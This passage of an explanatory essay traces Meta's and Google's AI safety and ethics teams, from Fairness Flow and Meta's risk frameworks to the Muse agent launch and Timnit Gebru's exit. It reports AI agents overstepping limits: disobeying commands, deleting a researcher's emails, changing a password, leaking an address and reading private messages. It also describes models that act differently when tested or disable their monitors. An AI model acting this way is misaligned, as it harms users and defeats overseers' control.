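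If LeCun's figures were right, they would be good evidence that Facebook alone does not cause polarisation, but they would not show that its algorithms had no effect on Americans, the question the company's own researchers had studied. One former researcher told Hao that his team had repeatedly found that models built to maximise engagement showed users increasingly extreme opinions.

LeCun also defended the company's record in Myanmar, where Facebook had helped to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority that became victims of genocide. He wrote that Facebook had removed the government's fake accounts, hired moderators who spoke Burmese and built software to translate Burmese and detect hate speech. He conceded that the company had not acted quickly enough to prevent "some bad things". These measures all dealt with finding and removing posts, but Hao's main complaint was that the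 recommendation models kept promoting whatever the moderators missed. LeCun's quoted replies did not address that complaint.

The tweets quoted in The Next Web do not identify a particular factual error. Hao's magazine, MIT Technology Review, did correct its suggestion that Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of global policy, had used the Responsible AI team's fairness tool. Members of his staff had in fact relied on their own idea of fairness.

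In the quarrel, LeCun defended Facebook against the charge that it had given the Responsible AI team too narrow a task, but this does not show that he opposed the team. He had started the thread by announcing a new Facebook paper on fairness. Hao said Facebook had given her an early draft of the paper and timed its publication to complement her article, which the company expected to cover its progress on bias.

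At a House hearing two weeks later, Representative Debbie Dingell cited Hao's report and asked Zuckerberg whether his 2018 claim about rule-breaking posts was still true, according to MIT Technology Review's *Mark Zuckerberg still won’t address the root cause of Facebook’s misinformation problem* (2021). BuzzFeed News reported that Facebook had prepared an internal presentation on polarisation just after Hao's article. A former employee who had studied polarisation at Facebook called the presentation "corporate gaslighting disguised as a research brief", in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Facebook’s Playbook for Responding to Polarization Accusations* (2021).

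### Fairness Flow

The team developed Kloumann's tool into a system called Fairness Flow, which engineers could use to compare a model's accuracy for different groups of people. For example, they could test face-detection software on several skin tones or speech recognition on several accents.

Fairness Flow's guidelines gave engineers four definitions of fairness to choose from, and a model could be fair under one but unfair under another. Suppose a speech recogniser correctly transcribes 95% of words spoken in one accent and 90% in another. The recogniser is unfair if fairness means equal accuracy, but fair if it means at least 85% accuracy for everyone. An engineer who chose the first definition might collect more recordings of the second accent and retrain the model before launch, while one who chose the other could launch it unchanged.

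The definition of fairness mattered even more for misinformation. The team wrote that if conservatives or liberals posted a larger share of false material, a fair detector should flag a larger share of that side's posts. Kaplan's staff held that a detector was unfair if it affected conservatives more than liberals.

Suppose two political groups each publish 1,000 posts, of which 100 are false in the first group and 50 in the second. A detector that catches 80% of each group's false posts and flags no true ones will flag 80 posts from the first group and 40 from the second. The Responsible AI team would have called that fair. To satisfy Kaplan's staff without flagging true posts, engineers would have to reduce the number flagged in the first group from 80 to 40, so the detector would miss 60 of that group's 100 false posts.

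A former researcher told Hao that something similar happened with a detector of medical misinformation. It noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, but Kaplan's staff blocked it until the researchers removed the difference between political groups, a change that the researcher said made the model useless. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied a pattern of such interference and would not comment on the record about retraining misinformation models. These disputes show that the policy staff could stop a model. Many of them happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, so they do not show that the tool failed.

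In 2021 the Responsible AI team could not require groups working on the news feed, advertising or other products to test their models with Fairness Flow, and nobody enforced the guidelines on which definition of fairness to use. Engineers' pay still depended partly on engagement and growth. An engineer who found a fairness problem therefore had to decide whether to spend time on a fix that might not improve either measure.

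Fairness Flow only measured differences and left others to fix them, but Meta changed who saw advertisements for housing, jobs and credit. Meta's *Responsible AI* explains that users' interests and competition from other advertisers can affect which groups see an advertisement, even when the advertiser doesn't target a particular group. Meta assembled staff from its civil rights, engineering, research, policy and product teams in 2022, and developed a machine-learning system to distribute these advertisements more evenly.

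Meta had a legal reason to change its advertising. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had earlier alleged that Facebook's algorithms inferred users' race and used it to decide who saw housing advertisements, which is illegal. Falsehoods in the news feed did not expose the company to a similar discrimination claim. It is therefore hard to tell whether Meta changed its advertising because its staff had found a good solution or because it needed to reduce its legal risk.

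### The reorganisations of 2022

In June 2022 Andrew Bosworth, who had replaced Schroepfer as Meta's chief technology officer, announced that Meta would break up its central AI organisation.

In *Building with AI across all of Meta* (Meta, 2022), Bosworth wrote that a central organisation had some advantages but made it hard to build AI deeply into products. Most of the engineers who worked on recommendations, advertising and user protection would therefore join the product engineering team. FAIR went to the research arm of Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality division, with LeCun as one of its three leaders. The Responsible AI team joined a group called Social Impact.

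Pesenti drew up the plan and left the company soon afterwards. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) compared the plan with efforts at Google and Microsoft to spread AI beyond their research units. In 2019, 37% of large AI companies had a central AI group, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

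Bosworth justified the change in terms of developing AI and gave no separate reason for moving the people who looked for its harms. The change also left the Responsible AI team in a different part of the company from many of the engineers it needed to persuade. Meta, however, later told Fortune (2023) that Responsible AI staff had become more closely integrated with product design groups, and the team's director, Esteban Arcaute, said the work was still a priority.

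According to Insider's sources, as summarised by Benzinga, the team shrank after it moved to Social Impact, to an estimated 25 people by October 2023, and its work shifted towards legal compliance. One person at Meta described the new aim as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti dated the shift to 2022, when Arcaute ran the team's engineering. He called it reasonable but acknowledged that not everyone welcomed it.

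The team had still produced more than 20 "system cards", public explanations of how AI recommends content on Facebook and Instagram. Some insiders thought this had taken too long. The cards covered the recommendation systems that Hao had accused the company of neglecting, but they explained how those systems chose posts without changing the selection.

### The Responsible Innovation team

In September 2022 Meta closed a separate group with a similar name, Responsible Innovation. Fortune (2022) linked the closure to cost-cutting while Meta's share price and profits were falling. The team had included about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers (Fortune, 2023).

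Responsible Innovation's engineers and ethicists looked for harm in products generally, including harm not caused by a faulty model. PC Gamer, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that they advised the designers of Facebook Dating not to let users filter potential partners by race. Testing with a tool such as Fairness Flow could not have settled whether to offer that filter, because it might work perfectly and still be a bad idea.

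Meta said it remained committed to the team's aims but preferred separate teams for specific issues, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*. The company expected most of the staff to stay at Meta in other jobs. Six months later it told Fortune that most were still there and worked directly with product teams. That suggests Meta kept much of their expertise, but it doesn't show how often product managers took their advice.

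### The dispersal in November 2023

The Information, a technology news site, first reported that Meta was breaking up the Responsible AI team, and Meta confirmed it on 18 November 2023. In *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*, Kaur (2023) reported for Reuters that most of the staff would move to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure. If the team still had 25 people, as Insider had estimated, at least 13 would move to generative AI.

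Meta had created its generative AI group that February to develop products that produce text and images. A spokesperson said the company wanted to bring the staff closer to the development of its main products and technologies. According to the spokesperson, the staff would keep working to prevent harm and would support "relevant cross-Meta efforts" on responsible AI, and the changes would help Meta expand this work to meet future needs.

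There is a good case for moving the team's staff into the generative AI group. Meta was putting generative AI into its advertising tools and its chatbot, and embedded staff could influence those products while engineers were still designing them. The Responsible AI team had also struggled to get anyone to use its tools, and staff inside the generative AI group might have found that easier.

The main objection to the break-up is that it left no central team to compare problems across Meta's products or argue with the generative AI group from outside. Schroepfer had given Hao a similar reason for creating the team. He said Facebook set up a dedicated team when an area was important and poorly defined, and that the central team was "still needed" after product teams took on more of the work. Generative AI was important and poorly defined in 2023, so his argument would have supported sending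 some specialists to the new group while keeping others together.

The move also weakened the independence of testing. Two months after LeCun told senators that the group's duties included independent testing of models, most of its staff joined the division that developed Meta's generative AI products. They could still find faults, but those faults might now delay their own managers' launches. Meta could have protected them by letting them report serious concerns to someone outside the division, but it mentioned no such arrangement in its statement to Reuters.

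The loss was smaller than the team's name may suggest, because the team had already shrunk, spent much of its time on legal compliance and had never had clear power to stop a release. Meta did lose a group with its own manager, who could set priorities that differed from those of the product teams and complain when those teams ignored the group.

Outside commentators suggested other motives. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University speculated to TechTarget that Meta might have wanted the team to contribute more to revenue, or might have redistributed its staff for strategic reasons, or both. Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) placed the change near the end of what Zuckerberg had called Meta's "year of efficiency", a period of layoffs and merged teams. Cost probably explains the team's earlier loss of staff better than its dispersal, since moving people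 to other groups does not by itself save their salaries. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* noted that X, formerly Twitter, and Microsoft had also cut staff who did similar work.

Little is known about what the staff did next. When Meta confirmed the break-up, it promised they would keep working on responsible AI, but that was only a statement of intent. There appears to be no independent account of how many still worked on risk a year later, or of any product they changed or delayed. Without one, it is impossible to say whether embedding the staff made them more effective or whether they gradually became ordinary product engineers.

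### Whether LeCun had a part in it

There is no public evidence that LeCun caused, recommended or opposed the dispersal. The reports in Reuters and Newsio do not mention him, and he does not seem to have commented on it publicly at the time. Executives may have consulted him privately, but nobody has reported it.

LeCun had no obvious way to order the change, given the duties he had described to the Senate. The 2022 reorganisation had also put his laboratory and the Responsible AI team in different parts of the company. That same year, Bosworth chose Joelle Pineau, another of FAIR's leaders, to lead a new group that would review progress in AI across Meta.

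LeCun's known statements about the team's work were favourable. He publicised Facebook's fairness research in 2021 and cited the team's testing to defend Llama 2. He dismissed catastrophic risk, but that would have given him little reason to close a team that worked mostly on bias, legal compliance and explanations of recommendation systems. He may have thought, as Meta's management did, that such work belonged in product teams, but he is not on record as saying so.

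Meta did not name the person who made the decision. Because the staff moved from one part of the company to others, the decision probably needed approval from an executive senior to the managers on both sides. That executive could have been Zuckerberg or someone who reported to him.

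## Meta since 2023: risk review, LeCun's departure and new safety staff

LeCun stayed at Meta for two years after the company dispersed its Responsible AI team, and left at the end of 2025. If his scepticism had been holding safety work back, that work should have grown after he left, and some of it did in 2026. But the comparison is rough, because Meta also hired a new head of AI, built more capable models and launched a new kind of product within about 15 months.

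### Automated risk review

Meta removed much of the human review of its products while LeCun was still chief AI scientist. For years, reviewers had checked new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for threats to privacy, harm to children and the spread of false or toxic material. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Their report drew on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees.

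Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases an AI system immediately returns a list of risks and requirements for addressing them, and the team itself confirms that it has met those requirements before launch. Humans review a project if it involves a new kind of risk or if the team asks for their opinion.

A product could not launch without the old reviewers' approval, a power the Responsible AI team never clearly had. In that respect, the 2025 change to the review process weakened internal checks more than the better-known dispersal of that team in 2023.

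Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But according to the documents, the company was considering automation in sensitive areas including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Both accounts could be true if Meta automated only the routine cases in those areas, but the system would then have to identify which cases were not routine. If, for example, Meta automated the reviews of 900 out of 1,000 projects, and 2% of those 900 carried a serious risk that the questionnaire failed to reveal, 18 such projects would launch without human review. An audit might find them only after launch.

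Zvika Krieger, who directed Meta's Responsible Innovation team until 2022, doubted that product teams would fill the gap. He told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch products and not mainly on privacy. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks, though he agreed that Meta could streamline its reviews. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could reduce duplicated work as long as people checked the results.

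Outside rules limited how far Meta could go. Current and former employees said a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, required the company to review products for privacy. Decisions about products and data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's Irish headquarters. Allyn and Bond, whose story does not mention LeCun, pointed to competition from companies such as TikTok and OpenAI, and to Zuckerberg's efforts to win favour with President Trump, as reasons. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, had announced the change to staff in March as a way of "empowering product teams".

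### The job cuts of October 2025

Meta made two cuts in the same week that autumn. On 22 October it confirmed that it was cutting about 600 jobs from its AI division. According to AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs* (2025), the jobs were in LeCun's old laboratory, FAIR, and in the units for AI products and infrastructure. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reported that the company spared TBD Lab, a new group with many of its highly paid recent recruits.

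Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, explained the cuts in a memo, writing that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". R&D World cited people who had told CNBC that the division was considered "bloated" and that FAIR and the product teams were competing for computing power. Some former members of the Responsible AI team may have been among the 600, but there appears to be no public count.

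The second cut was to the risk organisation. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, cited a Business Insider report that Meta had removed an unspecified number of jobs there on 23 October. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025) cited a New York Times figure of more than 100. Most of the affected employees had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Protti told staff that moving from manual reviews to a more automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". That may be right for routine legal checks, but outsiders cannot judge the claim without knowing how many serious risks each process missed.

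Wang explained one set of cuts by the need for faster decisions, while Protti explained the other by saying that software had taken over the work. Meta shrank both the laboratory LeCun had founded and the staff who checked the company's products in the same week, which is hard to explain as a chief scientist's victory over his critics.

### Wang, Zhao and LeCun's departure

Wang had arrived that June. Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which he had co-founded to supply data for training AI models, and hired him to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2026) describes him as Meta's first chief AI officer. In July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on ChatGPT, chief scientist of the division. Zhao was to set its research agenda with Wang and Zuckerberg.

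LeCun kept the title of chief AI scientist, but Meta had him report to Wang instead of the chief product officer. The company now had two chief scientists, and Zhao, not LeCun, worked on the models it was spending the most to develop. After the summer of 2025, LeCun no longer set the direction of Meta's most important AI research.

LeCun announced in November that he would leave at the end of the year. He planned to start a company to develop AI that understands the physical world, remembers, reasons and plans, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. He thinks LLMs lack these abilities. He wrote that Meta would be a partner because some of the research overlapped with its commercial interests and some did not. After leaving, he told the Financial Times that some people at Meta would have liked him to stop saying publicly that LLMs were a dead end on the way to superintelligence,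 meaning AI far more capable than people. He also said that Wang lacked research experience.

LeCun's account is about which research Meta should pay for and who should direct it. He did not say he left because the company took safety too seriously or not seriously enough. The closest thing to a safety dispute was over open models. Fortune reports that Meta turned away from its commitment to them after the Scale AI deal. LeCun, though supposedly a sceptic about AI risk, regarded open models as a protection against concentrated power, so he would have objected that Meta was giving up a safeguard.

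When LeCun left, Wang had been in charge of Meta's AI work for about six months. This also complicates the before-and-after comparison, because any change in 2026 could be due as much to Wang's arrival as to LeCun's departure.

### Meta's safety framework

Meta published its first policy on catastrophic risk, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, ten months before LeCun left as chief AI scientist. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026 the company replaced it with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which added loss of control, a danger LeCun had thought it premature to worry about.

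The framework starts from outcomes that Meta wants to prevent. For each one, staff and outside experts describe a threat scenario, which is a chain of events that could lead to that outcome. They then test whether a model has the abilities the scenario requires. In one cybersecurity scenario, a model automatically finds and exploits software flaws that would take a team of experts at least a month to find. In another scenario, a small group with little skill carries out complex chemical or biological work.

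Meta assesses the risk of losing control of a model by checking whether two safeguards could fail, namely its ability to understand the model before release and its ability to monitor it afterwards. A model might detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. It might also disable the software that monitors it. Meta chose this approach because it can test for such failures now but cannot list every disaster they might lead to.

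Meta first rates a model without its safeguards.

| Rating before safeguards | Meaning | What Meta undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but could not contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario | Release it, with protections that depend on the test results and the type of release |
| High | Release could contribute substantially to such a scenario | Release it only if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
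| Critical | Further development could contribute substantially to such a scenario, or release could make one possible in a way that safeguards cannot prevent | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and release it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

The second version is stricter than version 1.1 in some ways and looser in others. Version 1.1 based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while a substantial contribution is now enough for a high rating. Meta also promised in version 1.1 to "stop development" if a model reached the critical level and the company could not reduce the risk, but the equivalent passage in the new version omits that phrase. Meta still promises to continue only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower, which could amount to a pause. But Meta itself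 judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and at the critical level it promises extra protection for the model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

The chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk have the authority to release a model, and they assign the rating together. One passage allows either of them to approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards, but another requires the chief AI officer's approval for release. The chief AI officer also supervises the director and must provide enough people, money and computing power for the safety work.

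Wang therefore has an authority over releases that LeCun never seems to have had. He also has a conflict of interest, since he is in charge of building the models. As checks on him, a separate governance group periodically reviews Meta's risk management, and the board oversees compliance. Employees can report breaches anonymously, but their reports go to Wang, as chief AI officer, and the director as well as to the governance group, even when the complaint is about Wang.

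The framework also leaves out many serious harms. It covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools alone, and either immediate or irreversible. Meta assigns the rest to other safety processes, including a mandatory risk review for every launch. This is apparently the same kind of review that Meta had begun to automate in 2025, so the company was adding tests for rare disasters after reducing human scrutiny of more ordinary harms.

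### What Meta found in its 2026 models

Meta introduced the new framework on the day it launched Muse Spark, the first major model developed under Wang. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says the company tested Muse Spark before and after adding protections, using thousands of scenarios designed to expose weaknesses. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, violence, child safety and political bias. Meta also planned to monitor the model in use because "no evaluation is exhaustive".

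Meta assessed its own product, Muse Spark, and concluded that it was not autonomous enough to pose a loss-of-control risk. The company promises to publish a report with each major release describing its tests, safeguards and reasons for going ahead, so other researchers will have some information to examine.

Muse Wonder, a later model, came closer to the thresholds. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reported in October that Meta could not rule out a high rating for chemical and biological misuse when it tested the model without safeguards. With protections in place, Meta put the remaining risk at moderate or lower and released the model, following the procedure the framework requires. However, Meta said a full report with more safety evaluations would come "soon", so the public could use Muse Wonder before other researchers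 could study all the evidence for releasing it.

### The Virtue AI hires

In June 2026 Meta recruited the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that attacked customers' AI systems to find weaknesses and sold software to limit what those systems could do. Its earlier clients and partners included Anthropic, OpenAI and a US government standards institute. An internal memo, quoted in People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, called keeping AI products safe and trustworthy "foundational" as Meta supplied them to billions of people.

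Two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to Nat Friedman, who ran AI products, and the third, Sanmi Koyejo, to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. Meta did not set up the newcomers as a central safety team. Song's job was also broader than safety. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, reported that Meta had made her vice-president of AI research, and quoted her as wanting agents that were "economically valuable". An agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as booking a trip or buying a product.

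The arrangement lasted four months. In *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor on 2 October that Meta was letting the group go. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, attributed this to clashing work styles and said that Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and severe risks. There is no public evidence that Song or her colleagues had objected to a product. By autumn, Meta had lost the best-known addition to its safety staff since LeCun left.

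### The delay and release of Muse

Friedman's main product was Muse, an agent that runs on the Muse Spark model and can operate apps and software for its user. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent* describes its launch in detail. Meta had a releasable version by April 2026, according to Vishal Shah, its vice-president of AI products, but spent several more months on safety. In tests with employees, Muse had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy things from fraudulent websites.

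Staff had reason to be careful, because in February a different agent had taken over the computer of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, and deleted her emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

In August an agent from Instinct, a start-up of 14 people, became popular. Three people with knowledge of the meeting said Zuckerberg feared losing Meta's competitive edge and so told Wang and Friedman that Muse was ready for release despite the risks. Wang and Friedman knew about recent problems in testing, including Muse changing a user's password without permission. Meta launched Muse on 8 September. A spokesperson denied that Zuckerberg had acted because of Instinct and said the company had delayed Muse for months "to make sure we got this right".

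Both the delay and the order to launch appear to be real. Meta lost time in a competitive market by delaying, so the delay is better evidence of concern for safety than a speech or a job title. But the account also suggests that this concern had a limit, which Zuckerberg set. After the launch, Muse gave a user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace and read another user's private messages, both without permission.

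The framework would have been little help to anyone who wanted a longer delay, because it covers catastrophes. The concerns in this case were ordinary product risks, such as a stolen address or a changed password, which can seriously harm one person but are far less severe. The chief executive made the decision.

### Reasons for the change

LeCun's departure explains little of this. He had no known authority over risk review, the framework or Muse, and Meta began its work on catastrophic risk before he left. His absence may have made it easier for colleagues to discuss loss of control, but there is no direct evidence of that.

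Zuckerberg, Meta's most powerful sceptic of AI doom, remained after LeCun left. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he said he was surprised that so many AI developers' statements were "filled with doom". He called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argued against concentrating AI in a few institutions, much as LeCun had. Yank-Jacobs (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that Zuckerberg did not join the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when they called for "pacing" AI development that September.

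Zuckerberg gave his own explanation in a post that month, arguing that people will not want agents that ignore their intentions, so companies have a natural incentive to align them, according to the Free Press Journal. In the full post, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that laboratories also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He cited the Muse delay as an example of a company acting without waiting for its rivals, and said that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas.

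Meta may have delayed Muse because of demands from customers, who notice when an agent buys from a fraudulent shop. But customers do not seem to have punished Meta much for the faults that remained. By October more than 6.6 million people had downloaded Muse, and 1.8 million used it every day. Customers also have less reason to demand protection for other people than for themselves. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack would prefer a model with fewer safeguards, and the victims may not be Meta's customers.

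Liability could cover some of those cases. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. The lawsuit came too late to influence the framework or the Muse delay, but it may affect what Meta does next. Fear of liability protects less well against a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what a company could pay.

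The best-supported explanation for the extra testing is that the models became more capable. When Meta announced Muse Spark, it said it had evaluated the model extensively because it could reason about scientific subjects with both useful and harmful applications. The framework also ties tests to ability. For example, once a model can write code to a certain standard, staff would normally check whether it could help with cyberattacks. Muse Wonder then did well enough on chemical and biological tests that Meta had to show its safeguards worked. If Meta followed its policy, a more capable model would have created this work whoever was chief scientist.

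Wang's beliefs may also have contributed. On 22 November 2026 he warned publicly that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better successors. He also criticised people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable. LeCun, who dismissed the risk of losing control when he was a prominent scientist at Meta, would reject much of what its AI chief now says.

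Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) reported that social media users questioned the warning because Wang was himself leading Meta's attempt to build superintelligence. Wang defended Meta's record the next day, and TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as "proud" of what he and Zuckerberg had done, including the Muse delay. He added that Zuckerberg had asked all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve people instead of making AI improve itself. Meta says it has made that commitment. The commitment limits the share of computing power, not the amount, so a company that keeps building data centres can honour it while using more computing power for self-improving AI every year.

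Expansión noted that Wang's original warning contained no specific proposal for changing the industry's course. He has unusual power to change Meta's course, because he approves its models and controls the resources of the staff who test them. But when Zuckerberg wanted to release Muse in August, Wang knew about the failed tests and the launch went ahead.

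## Google in 2020 and 2021: Jeff Dean and the Ethical AI team

In 2020 Jeff Dean had the authority over Google's Ethical AI team that LeCun seems to have lacked over Meta's Responsible AI team. He used it that December in a dispute over a research paper, and within three months the team had lost both its leaders.

In 2020, Dean was the senior vice president in charge of Google's AI research division, according to Fortune (2020). Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* put his staff at more than 3,000 in April 2021. He became chief scientist in 2023, when Google merged its Google Brain laboratory with DeepMind, according to the Wikipedia article *Jeff Dean*. He had more formal power in 2020 than that later title suggests. Pinggy's *Jeff Dean Left Google After 27 Years to Automate the Scientific Method* (2026) reports that he left the company in August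 2026.

### From the team to Dean

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team together and reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran Google Brain researcher (not the Yoshua Bengio who testified to the Senate). By November 2020, Samy Bengio reported to Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in the research division that Dean ran. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, called Dean Gebru's "boss's boss" when she joined in 2018, so Google apparently added a layer of management between them after that.

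Dean had helped build the team. He invited Gebru to consider joining Google after a 2017 dinner for Black AI researchers, and later approved more staff so the team could hire a wider range of people. In February 2018, seven months before she started at Google, Gebru co-published a widely noticed study showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with white men.

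Mitchell had started the team in 2017, when two colleagues asked her to manage them, and it grew to about a dozen people. It persuaded the developers of Gmail's suggested replies to stop using "he" by default for engineers. It created "model cards", short public descriptions of where a model works well and fails, which Google's cloud division adopted. The team also helped Google limit its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any use.

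The team had no power to require such changes. Mitchell sometimes wrote code for product teams herself because Google did not regularly provide engineers for the work. The team could also influence the company by publishing. Gebru told Bloomberg that when she could not change things internally, she would sometimes "get papers out externally", and that the attention then changed things inside Google. A manager who blocked one of the team's papers therefore also took away much of its influence.

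### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other responsible-AI teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's. That month Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they began a paper with Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and one of Bender's students. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reviewed existing research and contained no new experiments. It dealt mainly with energy use, training data and the way fluent text can mislead readers.

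Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that training one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. That figure was extreme because it included an automated search for the model's best design. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the same research put a single training run of BERT, one of Google's language models, at 1,438 pounds, or about 0.65 tonnes. That is less than one four-hundredth of the larger figure. But developers train a model many times before they finish it, and Bender and colleagues noted that running a popular model may eventually use far more energy than training it. They also thought the environmental harm fell on the wrong people, since rising seas threaten the Maldives, whose residents gain little from ever larger models of English.

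They objected to the training data because a huge collection of web pages does not represent everyone. OpenAI had gathered text for an earlier model, GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users linked to. About two-thirds of American Reddit users were men, and a similar share were under 30. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. One large dataset excluded every page that contained any of about 400 banned words, most of them related to sex, and Bender and colleagues expected this to remove many pages by and for gay and transgender people.

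"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" used the term "documentation debt" for the situation where a developer's dataset is undocumented and already too large to document, so nobody can properly check what text a model was trained on. The paper recommended budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget would cover.

The third concern gave the paper its title. Bender and colleagues argued that a language model puts words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to what they mean, so it resembles a parrot guided by probabilities. People are used to finding an intention behind sentences and will find one in a model's output too. The paper gives the example of a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Software translated this into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Whether language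 models understand anything is still disputed, but a fluent mistranslation can mislead a reader either way.

These criticisms affected search, Google's most valuable business. Google researchers had invented the Transformer, the design behind BERT and its rivals, and Schwab (2021) wrote in *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* that such models were involved in almost every English query on Google. Bender and colleagues warned that a biased model could affect search results if a company used it to add terms to people's queries. They mentioned BERT more than a dozen times, though they also criticised OpenAI's GPT-3. Their recommendations were probably more awkward for Google than their criticisms. Google's researchers were building more powerful successors to BERT, and limiting datasets to what could be documented would have made that much harder.

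### From submission to exit

Dean knew about the paper early. In October he wrote a glowing annual review of Gebru, in which he suggested she help other teams develop language models in line with Google's AI principles. When she told him about the draft, he replied that the subject was outside his expertise but he would learn from reading it. Gebru also told the communications department about the paper.

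The authors submitted the paper that month to an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes the emails in which Gebru and Dean described the review. Dean wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper and had received this one a day before the deadline. Gebru wrote that she had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began writing. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google did not enforce the two-week rule evenly. Dean also wrote that someone at Google had approved the paper before it was submitted.

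About a week before Thanksgiving, Kacholia called Gebru to a video meeting at roughly two hours' notice and told her to withdraw the paper or remove all the Google authors' names by Friday 27 November. Gebru recalled Kacholia saying that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable.

On Thursday 26 November, Thanksgiving Day, Samy Bengio read Gebru a document listing the paper's faults. Kacholia had told him not to give her a copy. According to Gebru's notes, the anonymous reviewers complained that the paper treated topics "casually" and was too bleak, and claimed that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. They suggested no specific edits. The next day, Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper.

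On Monday 30 November Kacholia asked Gebru to confirm that she would withdraw the paper or remove the names. Gebru complained on Twitter of "censorship and intimidation". The next day she sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her departure didn't unsettle her team too much.

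She sent the second email, which was mostly about diversity, to a mailing list for women at Google Brain and their allies. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody held the company's leaders accountable, and described what had happened to her paper as "silencing marginalized voices".

Kacholia ended Gebru's employment on the evening of Wednesday 2 December. Gebru, who was on holiday in Texas, first heard the news from a member of her team. The Alphabet Workers' union newsletter *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru* reported that nobody had consulted Samy Bengio, or even told him, beforehand. Bengio wrote publicly that he stood by Gebru.

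### Resignation or dismissal

Google has maintained that Gebru resigned. Dean told staff that she had threatened to leave unless the company met her conditions, which included telling her the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and that Google accepted her decision. Gebru says Google fired her, and she wrote on Twitter that Dean did it.

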